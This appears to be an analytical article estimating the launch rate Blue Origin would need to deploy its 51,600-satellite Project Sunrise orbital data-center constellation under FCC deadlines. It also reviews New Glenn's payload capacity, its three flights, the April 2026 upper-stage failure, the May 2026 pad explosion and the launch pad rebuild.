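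Blue Origin is unlikely to start in January 2027, however, because New Glenn is grounded and TeraWave has yet to launch. If it began deploying Project Sunrise at the start of 2030, the shorter timetable would require 8,600 satellites a year to deploy half the constellation by 2033 and the rest by 2036. The longer timetable would require about 4,700 a year, still slightly more than were launched worldwide in 2025. The three-year delay would raise the necessary rate by half on the shorter timetable and by about 27% on the longer one.

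## How many satellites one New Glenn could carry

The FCC's timetables set how many satellites Blue Origin must have in orbit by each date. The number of flights that takes depends on k, the number of satellites one New Glenn can deliver. Three limits apply, and the tightest one decides:

k = min(k_mass, k_volume, k_plane)

The mass limit is the payload New Glenn can lift to the intended orbit divided by the mass of one satellite, rounded down. The volume limit is the number of folded satellites that fit inside the fairing (the nose cone). The plane limit is the number of satellites still needed in the orbital planes that one flight can reach. Blue Origin has not published how much New Glenn can carry to sun-synchronous orbit or the mass of one satellite, so both need estimating.

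### The advertised payload

On its *Project Kuiper* page, Blue Origin advertises 45 metric tons to low Earth orbit for the 7x2, the version of New Glenn that has flown. The company expects more than 70 tons from the larger 9x4, whose launch pad was still under construction in October, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin to add new Florida launch pads* (2026).

Blue Origin's Project Sunrise application claims that "New Glenn" can lift 70 tons. That figure is for the 9x4 version. The existing version, the 7x2, lifts about a third less. Readers could easily apply the 70-ton figure to the 7x2, because it appears two sentences after the application says that the company has launched and reused New Glenn.

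Blue Origin's *New Glenn Payload User's Guide* (2018), written six years before the first flight, defines the 45-ton capacity as the mass New Glenn would "ultimately" deliver to a circular orbit 200 km up, tilted 51.6 degrees to the equator. That mass includes the dispenser, which holds and releases the satellites. Early flights would carry less because the company planned to hold back some performance as a safety reserve and release it gradually. The heavy-duty mounting described in the guide is for payloads of up to 37.2 tons, and customers with heavier payloads have to request a special arrangement.

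NASA's Launch Services Program similarly warns mission planners that the rocket performance available under its contracts often differs from what launch companies advertise.

### What a sun-synchronous orbit costs

A sun-synchronous orbit needs a particular tilt at each altitude. Putting Earth's size, the strength of its bulge and the Sun's apparent motion into the equation for the turning of an orbit gives

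cos i = −(a/12,352 km)^3.5

where i is the inclination and a is the orbit's radius, measured from Earth's center. Cos i comes to −0.129 at 500 km and −0.236 at 1,800 km, which reproduces the 97 and 104 degrees in Blue Origin's application. Cooper and Nikas (2026), in *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame*, calculated 102.0 degrees at 1,500 km, which fits the same curve.

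These inclinations cost New Glenn payload in three ways.

The first penalty is the lost help from Earth's rotation. A rocket on the pad at Cape Canaveral is already moving east with the ground at about 409 m/s. The part of that speed along the direction of flight is 465 m/s × cos i, where i is the orbit's tilt. For the guide's 51.6-degree orbit, the rocket gains 289 m/s. For a sun-synchronous orbit, cos i is negative, so the rocket loses 60 m/s at the bottom of Project Sunrise's range and 110 m/s at the top. The engines therefore have to supply 350 to 400 m/s more than they would for the guide's orbit.

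Reaching a higher altitude takes additional delta-v. Climbing from a circular orbit at 200 km to one at 500 km takes two engine burns totaling about 170 m/s, and climbing from 200 km to 1,800 km takes about 800 m/s.

A sun-synchronous launch heads almost due south, and from Cape Canaveral that path crosses populated southern Florida. A rocket can avoid it by flying southeast over the ocean, then turning right, but the turn wastes some of the speed it has gained. Suppose New Glenn reaches 2 km/s on a heading 25 degrees away from the one it needs. It then has to cancel 0.85 km/s of sideways speed and make up 0.19 km/s in the right direction. Doing this gradually while accelerating to orbit takes about 250 m/s of extra delta-v, though the actual amount depends on the route that safety officials allow.

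Blue Origin originally planned to fly high-inclination missions from a future pad at Vandenberg in California, where a rocket can fly south over open ocean. The site it hopes to use there is still undeveloped. Its 2018 guide, which describes that plan, gives the accuracy of low-orbit deliveries only for inclinations between 28 and 51.6 degrees.

| Extra speed compared with the advertised orbit (m/s) | 500 km | 1,800 km |
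|---|---:|---:|
| Lost help from Earth's rotation | 350 | 400 |
| Climb from 200 km | 170 | 800 |
| Detour from Florida | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 770 | 1,450 |

A published figure for a similar orbit gives a rough check. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) lists about 11 km/s as the total speed a rocket must supply to reach a steeply tilted orbit at 1,600 km. Reaching low orbit usually takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to drag and gravity. Adding the extra speed given above for 1,600 km makes the total about 10.8 km/s.

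### From speed to payload

Two published payload figures allow an estimate of how much capacity New Glenn loses when an orbit requires more speed. The guide lists 45 tons to low orbit and 13.6 tons to geostationary transfer orbit, an elongated orbit that communications satellites use on the way to their final position. Reaching the transfer orbit takes about 2.35 km/s more than reaching the advertised low orbit.

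The second stage does this extra work. Its engines expel gas at about 4.36 km/s, and by the rocket equation the mass left after a gain in speed Δv is the starting mass times e^(−Δv/4.36). That remaining mass includes the empty stage and its reserves as well as the payload. Solving for the value that fits both published payloads gives about 30 tons for the stage, and therefore

payload ≈ 75 × e^(−Δv/4.36) − 30 tons

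The formula gives a payload of 45 tons with no extra speed and 13.7 tons with an extra 2.35 km/s. For Project Sunrise's orbits, it gives about **33 tons at 500 km and 24 tons at 1,800 km**. The 7x2 would therefore lose about a quarter of its advertised payload at the lowest altitude and nearly half at the highest.

These estimates could easily be off by several tons, because they are based on two design targets from 2018 and the detour is partly guesswork. They also leave out the fuel for bringing the second stage down from 1,800 km, where it would otherwise stay for centuries. That could take another three tons. Launching from California would avoid the detour and raise the payloads to about 37 and 27 tons.

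Not enough is public about the 9x4 to repeat the calculation. If it loses the same fractions of its payload capacity, its 70 tons would fall to about 51 tons at 500 km and 37 tons at 1,800 km.

Blue Origin could avoid much of the payload loss at high altitude by having the satellites raise their own orbits. New Glenn would release them at 500 km, in an orbit already tilted to 103.7 degrees, and they would climb using electric thrusters, powered by their large solar panels. These thrusters use little propellant but push gently, so the climb would take weeks or months. It would use propellant equal to about 4% of each satellite's mass, assuming a typical exhaust speed of 15 km/s. Each launch could then deliver roughly 31 tons of satellites to the highest orbits instead of 24. The orbital plane would at first turn about 0.8 degrees a day faster than needed to track the Sun, so Blue Origin would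 have to release the satellites in a plane that drifted into the dawn-dusk position as they reached their final altitude.

Constant sunlight also offsets some of the payload lost by launching to a sun-synchronous orbit. According to *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026), batteries and extra solar panels can make up about a third of the component mass of a satellite that computes continuously outside a dawn-dusk orbit. Such a satellite weighs 1.5 times as much as one that needs neither. The 7x2 could take about 42 tons to a 51.6-degree orbit at 500 km, but 42 tons of these heavier satellites would be equivalent to only 28 tons of satellites in permanent sunlight. The rocket can take 33 tons to a sun-synchronous orbit at the same height, so by this measure it could deploy more computing capacity there. The advantage is smaller in practice because the lowest dawn-dusk satellites still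 need batteries for the part of each year when they pass through Earth's shadow.

### How heavy the satellites might be

Broadband satellites give a lower bound on mass. Amazon Leo satellites appear to weigh a little under 600 kg each, since an Atlas V rocket carrying 27 of them lifts roughly 15 tons. Amazon ordered 120 New Glenn launches for that constellation in December, as Wall reported in *Rocket megadeal* (2026). Quoted figures for a single New Glenn range from about 48 to 61 satellites, which would weigh 27 to 35 tons.

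That is well short of 45 tons, even though Amazon Leo's orbits are much easier to reach than Project Sunrise's. The altitude of Amazon Leo's orbits explains a few tons of the shortfall. Safety reserves or limited fairing space may explain the rest. If reserves are the cause, early flights to sun-synchronous orbit would also carry less than 33 tons.

Starlink V3, the broadband satellite SpaceX designed for its much larger Starship rocket, weighs about two tons.

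Data-center satellites could be heavier because they need far more power and have to shed the resulting heat. *Rings in the Sky* (Boley, Lawler and Rein, 2026) reports that SpaceX filed a size of about 800 square meters for a Starmind satellite, including solar panels and radiators, and later raised the possibility of 1,500. Boley and colleagues found no detailed information for Project Sunrise, so they assumed its satellites would be essentially the same size as Starmind's. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives the approved Starmind satellites a length of 70 to 75 meters.

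One can estimate a satellite's mass from its area by first working out how much computing that area supports. *Orbital Data Centers* (Slava G., 2026) calculates that delivering one megawatt to computers in a sunny orbit takes 5,640 square meters of solar panels and 2,500 of radiators, or about 8.1 square meters per kilowatt. An 800-square-meter satellite would therefore run about 100 kW of computers. Slava G. estimated 34 to 59 kg of spacecraft per kilowatt, so the satellite would weigh 3.3 to 5.8 tons.

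Elon Musk expects much lighter satellites. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) cites his figure of 10,000 tons of satellites per gigawatt, or 10 kg per kilowatt. At that rate, the same satellite would weigh about one ton. The table applies both estimates to the areas in the companies' filings, including those of Starcloud and of Cowboy Space, which has proposed 20,000 data-center satellites.

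| Satellite | Filed area (m²) | Computing power (kW) | Tons at Musk's figure | Tons at Slava G.'s range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starmind | 800 | 98 | 1.0 | 3.3–5.8 |
| Starmind, larger option | 1,500 | 184 | 1.8 | 6.3–11 |
| Starcloud | 1,320 | 162 | 1.6 | 5.5–9.6 |
| Cowboy Space | 3,870 | 475 | 4.8 | 16–28 |

The powers and masses are estimates based on area, not company figures. Musk's number is a target from someone promoting the idea, while Slava G.'s comes from adding up the parts. A one-ton satellite with 800 square meters of panels and radiators would average 1.25 kg per square meter, including its computers. Even two tons would be impressively light for a satellite of that size, and five would not be surprising.

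Blue Origin could build smaller satellites. A 20-kW satellite would weigh between 0.7 and 1.2 tons even by Slava G.'s figures, so many more would fit on each rocket. But 51,600 of them would provide only about one gigawatt of computing, compared with about five gigawatts from the same number of satellites the size of Starmind's.

### Satellites per launch by mass

The table below shows how many satellites one New Glenn could carry within its mass limit, assuming each satellite weighs one, two or five tons. The columns headed "advertised" use Blue Origin's payload figures for low orbit, and the others use the estimated payloads to sun-synchronous orbit for launches from Florida.

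| Mass of one satellite | 7x2, advertised (45 t) | 7x2, 500 km (33 t) | 7x2, 1,800 km (24 t) | 9x4, advertised (70 t) | 9x4, 500 km (51 t) | 9x4, 1,800 km (37 t) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 ton | 45 | 33 | 24 | 70 | 51 | 37 |
| 2 tons | 22 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 25 | 18 |
| 5 tons | 9 | 6 | 4 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

All of these counts are slightly high because the dispenser also uses part of the rocket's payload capacity. A two-ton dispenser would reduce the 33 one-ton satellites to 31.

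The satellite's mass matters more than the choice of rocket. The 9x4 can carry a little over 50% more than the 7x2, while reducing satellite mass from five tons to one multiplies the number per launch by five or more. Taking the application's 70-ton figure at face value and assuming one-ton satellites gives 70 per launch. The 7x2, the version that has flown, could carry six five-ton satellites to 500 km.

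### Room in the fairing

New Glenn's fairing is seven meters wide, and Blue Origin advertises twice the volume of five-meter fairings. The guide lists at least 450 cubic meters of usable space. For heavy payloads, that space is about 6.3 meters across and 18.5 meters tall, with the top seven meters tapering toward the nose. A satellite as long as Starmind's would have to fold to about a quarter of its length to fit upright.

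The satellites must pack to an average of at least 73 kg per cubic meter, including the gaps between them, or they will fill the fairing before reaching the 33-ton payload limit. Thirty-three one-ton satellites would have 13.6 cubic meters each. If each has 800 square meters of panels and radiators, the folded layers could average only 17 mm thick, including the space needed for computers, fuel tanks and supports. At an average of 25 mm, only 22 satellites would fit.

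Heavier satellites would each have more room. Sixteen two-ton satellites could average 35 mm per layer, and six five-ton satellites could average 94 mm. Volume could therefore well rule out the most optimistic numbers in the table, but probably not the pessimistic ones.

The 9x4's planned fairing is 8.7 meters wide, which gives it about 55% more floor area for about 55% more payload. Unless the fairing is also taller, the satellites would have to pack about as densely as on the current New Glenn.

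### Filling the planes

Project Sunrise would have 52 to 172 orbital planes of 300 to 1,000 satellites each, and on these estimates a single New Glenn launch could not fill a plane. If each satellite weighs one ton and the rocket carries its full advertised 45 tons, a plane of 300 takes seven launches, because six deliver only 270. The seventh needs to carry only 30 satellites, so 15 places go unused unless it can also serve another plane.

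If a plane has S satellites and each launch can carry k, filling the plane takes S/k launches, rounded up, and the average load is S divided by that number. A plane of 300 satellites needs seven launches at a capacity of 45, for an average of about 43 per launch. Rounding up lowers the average more at a capacity of 33. Nine launches deliver 297 satellites and the last three need a tenth, so the average drops to 30. Blue Origin could avoid the tenth launch by putting 297 satellites in the plane, since its application gives only approximate numbers.

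Satellites released together must also spread out around their ring, which takes little propellant. A satellite 10 km below others at 500 km completes each lap slightly sooner, so it gains about 12 degrees a day on them. It could reach the far side of the ring in 15 days and then climb back, using about 11 m/s of speed changes in all.

Moving to another plane can be much harder. In ordinary low orbits, operators often let the planes drift apart, because orbits at different heights turn at different rates. Sun-synchronous planes all turn at the same rate, to keep pace with the Sun, so the angles between them don't change. *Space Postman and ATLAS* (2026) analyzes a space tug delivering eight small satellites to different sun-synchronous orbits. If the tug only waited in such orbits, or changed planes directly, it would need to change its velocity by more than 6 km/s, which would take almost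 nine times the propellant its tank could hold. It has to move temporarily to an altitude or inclination where its plane turns at a different rate.

Project Sunrise may avoid most of this problem. Boley and colleagues infer from Blue Origin's sample orbits that the planes are dawn-dusk rings stacked at different heights. Neighboring rings alternate between crossing the equator northward at dawn and at dusk, so their satellites travel in opposite directions. Neighboring rings are 5 to 10 km apart, so the next ring going the same way is only 10 to 20 km higher. A satellite could easily make the roughly 20 m/s change in velocity needed to move there and adjust its orbit's tilt. A launch that finished one ring could therefore carry extra satellites to start the next ring going the same way, and the seventh launch in the example would be full.

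Switching to a ring that orbits in the opposite direction would take a velocity change of about 15 km/s, so each flight would have to release all its satellites in one direction. This restriction hardly matters if half of the constellation orbits each way.

The plane limit becomes serious only if Blue Origin also spreads the rings around the dawn-dusk line. Boley and colleagues consider a version where the rings' equator crossings vary by up to 10 degrees either way, based on the tolerances in company filings. Moving a satellite directly between two rings 10 degrees apart would take a velocity change of about 1.3 km/s. To avoid that, the satellites would have to take a long detour through a drifting orbit, or Blue Origin would have to dedicate each launch to one ring and sometimes launch rockets that aren't full.

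## How many launches a year the plan would need

If each New Glenn carried 20 to 70 satellites, Blue Origin would need 738 to 2,580 launches to deploy all 51,600. Spread over fourteen years, that is 53 to 184 launches a year. These figures assume no satellite wears out before the last one is launched. If satellites last only five years, keeping the constellation full would take 147 to 516 launches a year.

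### Filling the constellation once

At their advertised payloads, the 7x2 could carry 45 one-ton satellites and the 9x4 70, but those payloads are optimistic for a sun-synchronous orbit. A load of 20 corresponds to satellites of about two tons.

| Launches needed | 20 per launch | 45 per launch | 70 per launch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total for 51,600 satellites | 2,580 | 1,147 | 738 |
| Per year over nine years | 287 | 127 | 82 |
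| Per year over fourteen years | 184 | 82 | 53 |

The plan would need a launch every four and a half days to meet the fourteen-year timetable with 45 satellites per launch, or one about every 30 hours to meet the nine-year timetable with 20 per launch.

These rates assume that launches begin on the day the FCC grants the license. If Blue Origin started seven years into a fourteen-year timetable, it would need to launch twice as often: 369, 164 or 105 times a year, depending on the load.

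The FCC's rules would allow such a late start, as long as Blue Origin had flown one working satellite by the seven-year deadline. At the doubled rate, it would have 29% of the constellation in orbit after nine years and 71% after twelve, above the required 10% and 50%.

At 45 satellites per launch, a three-year delay would mean 104 launches a year on the fourteen-year timetable and 191 on the nine-year one.

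Blue Origin is also unlikely to launch at an even pace, because a new rocket takes time to reach a high launch rate. If the rate rose steadily from zero over fourteen years, it would end at twice the average, or 164 launches a year with 45 satellites per launch. If Blue Origin instead launched only enough satellites to meet each deadline, it would need 287 launches a year in the last two years, also with 45 satellites per launch.

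### Replacing satellites that wear out

If Blue Origin launches 51,600 satellites evenly over fourteen years, or about 3,686 a year, and each one works for five years, the constellation will level off at about 18,400 working satellites.

In general, the number of working satellites settles at

working satellites = satellites launched per year × average life in years

To keep all 51,600 satellites working, Blue Origin has to launch a number each year equal to 51,600 divided by the average satellite life in years. Only the average matters, so this holds even if some satellites fail early and others last longer than expected.

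| Average life | New satellites per year to keep 51,600 working | Launches at 20 each | Launches at 45 each | Launches at 70 each | Working satellites if Blue Origin launches 3,686 a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 years | 10,320 | 516 | 229 | 147 | 18,400 |
| 7 years | 7,371 | 369 | 164 | 105 | 25,800 |
| 10 years | 5,160 | 258 | 115 | 74 | 36,900 |

The smallest number in the last column, 18,400 satellites, is only 36% of what Blue Origin asked to launch, but it is more than every operator's active satellites combined. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* (2026), a tally by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, lists 17,316 active satellites on 26 November.

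The lifetimes in the table are assumptions because Blue Origin has not published a figure for how long its satellites will work. Data Centre Magazine's *Project Sunrise* reports that the company plans to remove satellites from orbit within five years of the end of their operational life, but that only limits how long a retired satellite may stay up. Blue Origin might also retire working satellites if their processors become too outdated to be worth running, which would affect the launch rate in the same way as satellites wearing out.

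A short life removes much of the benefit of a long timetable. Satellites that last five years and are working at the fourteen-year deadline must have gone up in the last five of those years. Blue Origin would therefore need to launch about 10,320 a year during that period, whether the FCC gave it nine years or fourteen. Ignoring losses, the lowest steady rate that fills the constellation is

launches per year = N / (k × the smaller of T and L)

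where N is the number of satellites, k is the number per launch, T is the number of years available for launching and L is the average life. With a ten-year life, the nine-year timetable still requires 127 launches a year at 45 each, but the fourteen-year timetable requires 115 instead of 82.

Under the formula, a late start and a short satellite life don't add to each other's effect on the peak launch rate. If satellites last seven years, Blue Origin has to launch 7,371 of them a year in the final seven years even if it starts early, so waiting until year seven doesn't raise the peak.

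Blue Origin would have to keep replacing satellites after completing the constellation. If it finished in year fourteen of a 20-year license and its satellites lasted five years, it would need 61,920 more satellites to keep the constellation full for the remaining six years. That is 20% more than the original constellation, and would take 1,376 launches at 45 satellites per launch.

The FCC's license would not prevent this, because it limits how many satellites Blue Origin can operate at once. *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), the FCC order that adopted Part 100, lets operators launch replacements up to the authorized number. Replacements must have the same operating parameters as the satellites they replace, and a change to the authorized satellites generally needs new approval. Waiting for approval could slow Blue Origin down if it wants each generation to be substantially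 different.

### Whether worn-out satellites count toward the deadlines

Launching at an even rate over fourteen years would meet every FCC deadline if the agency counted all the satellites Blue Origin had ever launched. If the agency counts only working satellites, a five-year satellite life would leave the company with 36% of the constellation after twelve years, when it needs 50%. A seven-year life would give it exactly 50%, with no margin for failures. A ten-year life would give it 71%, enough to meet the twelve-year deadline, but it would still have 71% after fourteen years, when it needs the full constellation.

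The text of section 100.146, which contains the milestones, mostly supports counting only working satellites. A licensee that misses one of the later deadlines may from then on operate no more than "the number of functional satellites in an authorized orbit" at that time. It would be odd to count only working satellites when setting the penalty but include dead ones when deciding whether the licensee met the deadline.

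The wording leaves some room to count satellites that no longer work. To show compliance with the 10%, 50% and 100% deadlines, the licensee certifies that the satellites "have been launched" and that it has tested their operation in orbit. Read literally, that could be true of a satellite that worked for five years and then stopped. The FCC does not address this case in its discussion of the milestones. Blue Origin could ask the agency to clarify the rule, but planning on the lenient reading would be risky.

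The operator of a constellation in a processing round must also keep at least half of its authorized satellites working after the nine-year deadline, or lose authority for those not in orbit, apart from replacements. For Project Sunrise, half would be 25,800 satellites. If each satellite lasts five years, maintaining that number would take 5,160 new satellites a year, or 115 launches at 45 each. Section 100.146 contains no such requirement for constellations outside a processing round, so on the fourteen-year timetable Blue Origin could let the number fall after the last deadline.

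### Failed launches and dead satellites

Some rockets will fail, and some satellites will reach orbit but never work. If a fraction f of launches fail and a fraction d of the satellites are dead on arrival, the number of launches rises to

launches = N / (k × (1 − f) × (1 − d))

Satellites that die later reduce the average life, so the replacement calculation already includes them.

Worldwide, 321 of 329 orbital launch attempts succeeded in 2025, according to Jonathan's Space Pages, a failure rate of 2.4%. If launches failed at that rate and 2% of the remaining satellites were dead on arrival, Blue Origin would need 1,199 launches of 45 satellites each instead of 1,147, about 5% more. If it lost 5% of launches and 5% of the remaining satellites, it would need 1,271, or 11% more. If it lost 10% of launches and 5% of the remaining satellites, it would need 17% more.

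The number of dead Starlinks in orbit understates how many fail. Jonathan's Space Pages lists only 14, against 11,177 active ones. Starlinks fly low, where the thin upper atmosphere drags dead satellites down, and they leave the count when they burn up.

The delay after a failed launch can matter more than the lost satellites. If investigations and repairs grounded New Glenn for a total of one year, Blue Origin would have thirteen years to launch instead of fourteen. At 45 satellites per launch, it would need 88 launches a year instead of 82, an increase of nearly 8%. On the nine-year timetable, losing a year would raise the rate from 127 launches a year to 143, an increase of 12.5%.

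### Which assumption matters most

The table's baseline is 82 launches a year, based on 45 satellites per launch, an even pace over fourteen years, no losses, and satellites that outlast the deployment period. Each row changes one of these assumptions.

| Change | Launches per year |
|---|---:|
| None | 82 |
| 70 satellites per launch | 53 |
| 20 satellites per launch | 184 |
| 6 satellites per launch | 614 |
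| Nine years to launch instead of fourteen | 127 |
| Launches start after seven years | 164 |
| Average life of ten years | 115 |
| Average life of five years | 229 |
| 5% of launches fail and 5% of satellites are dead on arrival | 91 |

The launch rate depends most on how many satellites each rocket carries. The New Glenn 7x2 could carry an estimated six satellites of five tons each to 500 km. That mass is plausible if Blue Origin builds something the size of SpaceX's Starmind. At six per launch, deploying the whole constellation would take 8,600 launches. If each satellite lasted five years, keeping the constellation full would take 1,720 launches a year, or nearly five a day.

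The satellites' average life has the next largest effect. Reducing it from fourteen years to five multiplies the launch rate by 2.8, while the choice between the FCC's two timetables changes the rate by a factor of about 1.6 at most. Which deadlines apply therefore matters less than the size and lifetime of the satellites.

Blue Origin could also launch fewer satellites, which would reduce the launch rate in proportion. This option matters especially if the satellites are heavy, because 10,000 five-ton satellites might do about as much computing as 50,000 one-ton satellites. The two fleets would weigh about the same and need about as many launches, but the FCC's milestones depend on the number of satellites, so a company that chooses large ones has good reason to ask for a smaller authorization.

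### Compared with the whole world's launches

Aviation Week's *Global Orbital Launch Rate Jumped 25% In 2025* (2026) counts a record 329 launch attempts worldwide in 2025, including 165 Falcon 9 flights and three near-orbital test flights of SpaceX's Starship. The American analytics firm BryceTech gives a similar total of 325 launches in its *2025 Year in Review*. It also counts 4,544 spacecraft, 54% more spacecraft than in 2024.

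Growth slowed in 2026. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026) lists 72 launches and 1,216 spacecraft in the first quarter, and 81 launches and 1,150 spacecraft in the second. Doubling the half-year totals gives about 306 launches and 4,730 spacecraft for the year. By 5 December, 286 launches had taken place, which is consistent with that pace.

The next table compares Project Sunrise with McDowell's totals for 2025, assuming 45 one-ton satellites per launch. The launch total includes failed attempts.

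| | World in 2025 | Project Sunrise, even pace over fourteen years | Project Sunrise, kept full with a five-year life |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Launches per year | 329 | 82 | 229 |
| Satellites per year | 4,526 | 3,686 | 10,320 |
| Tons of satellites per year | 3,194 | 3,686 | 10,320 |

The fourteen-year plan looks more manageable by number of launches than by mass. Its 82 launches a year are a quarter of the 2025 worldwide total and half of what Falcon 9 flew. But at 45 tons each, they would carry 15% more than all the world's rockets did that year. Jonathan's Space Pages puts the total mass launched as payload in 2025 at 3,194 tons, an average of about 10 tons for each launch that reached orbit.

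If each satellite weighed two tons, deploying them evenly over fourteen years would mean launching 2.3 times the world's 2025 tonnage each year. At five tons each, it would mean 5.8 times. All the active satellites in orbit in late November 2026 together weighed about 11,640 tons, so even at one ton per satellite, the full constellation would weigh more than four times as much.

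## What New Glenn has done so far

New Glenn has flown only three times, while a fourteen-year deployment would need 53 to 184 launches a year. The first two flights delivered their payloads, but the third did not. The rocket for the fourth flight blew up on the launch pad during a test.

### Three flights

| Date | Payload | Mass (tons) | Planned destination | Delivered | First stage |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
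| 16 January 2025 | Blue Ring Pathfinder | not published | 2,400 × 19,300 km, tilted 30° | yes | lost |
| 13 November 2025 | ESCAPADE, two Mars probes | 1.07 | waiting orbit 1.5 million km from Earth | yes | landed |
| 19 April 2026 | BlueBird 7 | 6.1 | 460 km, tilted 49.4° | no | landed after its second flight |

Dunn (2025) reported in *Jeff Bezos’ Blue Origin finally launches massive New Glenn rocket* that New Glenn reached orbit on its first attempt. A prototype of Blue Ring, a maneuverable spacecraft that Blue Origin is developing, was aboard and stayed attached to the second stage. Dave Limp, Blue Origin's chief executive, said the orbit was within 1% of the target.

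The first stage was supposed to relight its engines to slow down and land on a ship in the Atlantic. The engines did not restart, and Blue Origin lost the stage, according to *FAA Closes New Glenn Mishap Investigation*. Flying magazine reported that Blue Origin drew up seven corrective actions and aimed to fly again in late spring.

The second flight came in November instead, 301 days after the first. It launched NASA's ESCAPADE mission, two small probes that will study how space weather affects Mars. This time the first stage landed on the ship, a first for the company, according to Scientific American. Only SpaceX had previously landed a booster vertically after an orbital launch.

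In January 2026, Blue Origin announced that the same first stage would fly again in late February, according to Space.com's *Jeff Bezos' Blue Origin will refly booster on next launch*. It flew on 19 April, 157 days after its first flight, and landed again. Blue Origin had replaced all seven engines for that flight. The Space Review's *The great launch constraint* quotes Limp as saying this was to test upgrades and save the original engines for later flights. Blue Origin has reused the first stage's tanks and structure, but has not yet reflown any of the stage's engines.

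In three flights, New Glenn has delivered its payload twice and landed its first stage twice. Only the November flight did both, and Blue Origin's promise of cheap launches depends on doing both routinely.

### The failure in April

BlueBird 7 was a communications satellite for AST SpaceMobile, which is building a network that connects directly to ordinary phones. New Glenn's second stage was supposed to fire once to reach a low orbit and again about an hour later to raise that orbit. One of the stage's two engines produced too little thrust on the second burn. The stage released the satellite into an orbit with a low point of about 265 km, where the atmosphere still causes considerable drag. AST SpaceMobile said the orbit was too low for the satellite's electric thrusters to correct, and gave up on the satellite.

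The FAA told Blue Origin to investigate and barred further flights until the agency had approved the final report, according to DW. The agency closed the case on 22 May. In a statement quoted in isstracker.pl's *Blue Origin completes investigation into New Glenn launch failure*, the FAA said the direct cause was a leak of very cold propellant that froze a hydraulic line and led to the loss of thrust. Blue Origin was vaguer, describing an "off-nominal thermal condition" before the second burn, according to Forrester (2026), *Blue Origin rocket approved for flight by FAA*. The company identified nine corrective actions, but neither it nor the FAA made them public.

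The grounding lasted 33 days. Forrester wrote that some observers had expected three to six months.

Project Sunrise's satellites would go to circular orbits at least 500 km up, which a rocket normally reaches by restarting its second stage, as New Glenn tried to do in April. Blue Origin could lose a full load of satellites if the second burn were weak. Electric thrusters might make up a small shortfall, but satellites with hundreds of square meters of panels would encounter heavy drag in an orbit as low as BlueBird 7's.

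### Light loads

BlueBird 7, at 6.1 tons, is the heaviest payload with a published mass that New Glenn has carried. That is about 14% of the 45-ton capacity to low Earth orbit that Blue Origin advertises.

ESCAPADE weighed much less, but getting to its destination takes about 3.2 km/s more than reaching low orbit. The formula used earlier to estimate New Glenn's payload gives about six tons for that trip, so the probes probably weighed less than a fifth of what the rocket could have sent.

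Blue Origin has not yet shown in flight that New Glenn can lift its rated 45 tons, or the 33 tons estimated for a sun-synchronous orbit at 500 km. That doesn't suggest the rocket falls short of its rating, since customers booked it for light payloads. The fourth flight would have been a much better test, because its 48 Amazon Leo satellites weighed about 27 tons, more than four times as much as BlueBird 7.

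New Glenn also has not flown to a sun-synchronous orbit or released a large batch of satellites. It has deployed three spacecraft in all, two in November and one in April, while a typical Project Sunrise launch might have to release dozens without collisions.

### The explosion in May

The next New Glenn rocket exploded on the pad on the evening of 28 May, six days after the FAA cleared New Glenn to fly and a week before the planned launch. Blue Origin had filled it with propellant for a static fire, a test in which the engines run while clamps hold the rocket to the pad. A fire broke out at the base as the seven first-stage engines ignited and throttled up. The explosion followed moments later and hurt nobody.

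The blast destroyed both stages and the transporter-erector, which carried New Glenn to the pad and tilted it upright. It also brought down a lightning tower and damaged the main support tower, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin vows to resume New Glenn flights by year’s end* (2026). That article says the satellites were not aboard. A later Spaceflight Now article says they were on top of the rocket, but this appears to be a mistake, because the earlier account describes the rocket as having no nose cone or payload.

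Some of the most valuable equipment survived. The propellant tanks, which take a long time to replace, and the water tower were in good shape. A nearby hangar protected three second stages and the first stage that had flown twice.

Blue Origin traced the explosion to the main oxygen valve on one of the first stage's BE-4 engines, and inspections of the wreckage confirmed it. Limp announced the finding in early August, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion* (2026). He said small changes to the valve would fix the problem and that technicians could quickly fit them to existing engines. Engineers were still working through other possible causes at the time. United Launch Alliance's Vulcan rocket uses a slightly different version of the BE-4, which also needed the change.

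The engine repair was simple, but it did little to solve the problem with the pad. Launch Complex 36 at Cape Canaveral was New Glenn's only launch site. SpaceX, by comparison, had two working pads in Florida and one in California.

### Rebuilding the pad

Crews cleared the wreckage in nine days. Limp said at first that the support tower could be repaired where it stood, but by late June workers were assembling a large crane to take it apart.

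Blue Origin decided not to build another transporter-erector and switched to a procedure it had been developing for the larger 9x4 version of New Glenn. Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin outlines return to flight logistics for its New Glenn rockets* (2026) describes the procedure. Technicians join the two stages on their sides in the hangar and move them to the pad, where a crane lifts the rocket upright onto the launch table. The same crane then lifts the payload, already enclosed in its nose cone, onto the rocket. The crane has to move clear before launch.

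This saved Blue Origin from waiting for a replacement machine, but it means the next launch will use a procedure the company has never used for a flight.

On 2 June, Limp promised to fly again before the end of the year. SpaceX veterans who had dealt with the aftermath of a Falcon 9 explosion on its pad in 2016 thought that was unrealistic. The target then moved:

- In October, Jeff Bezos told Fox News that he still expected a flight in December. SatNews' *Blue Origin Reconstructs Launch Complex 36 Tower, Targets November Return to Flight* (2026) gave an earlier month on 29 October, but nothing flew in November.
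- On 4 November, Limp told employees that the flight would slip to January 2027, blaming delays in rebuilding the pad, including bad summer weather. 凤凰网's *蓝色起源新格伦火箭因发射台重建延误复飞推迟至2027年1月* (2026), a Chinese account of CNBC's reporting, describes the memo. EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026) gives the same month.
- By 29 November, an air-traffic planning system called CADENA showed a provisional date of no earlier than 22 January, with another mission on 20 February, according to Galluccio (2026), in *New Glenn, ritorno al volo non prima del 22 gennaio 2027*.

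The last date probably reflects a further delay. A person familiar with the plans told CNBC that the January target was only about ten days later than the previous one. If the previous target was in December, as Bezos had said, the January target was no later than about 10 January.

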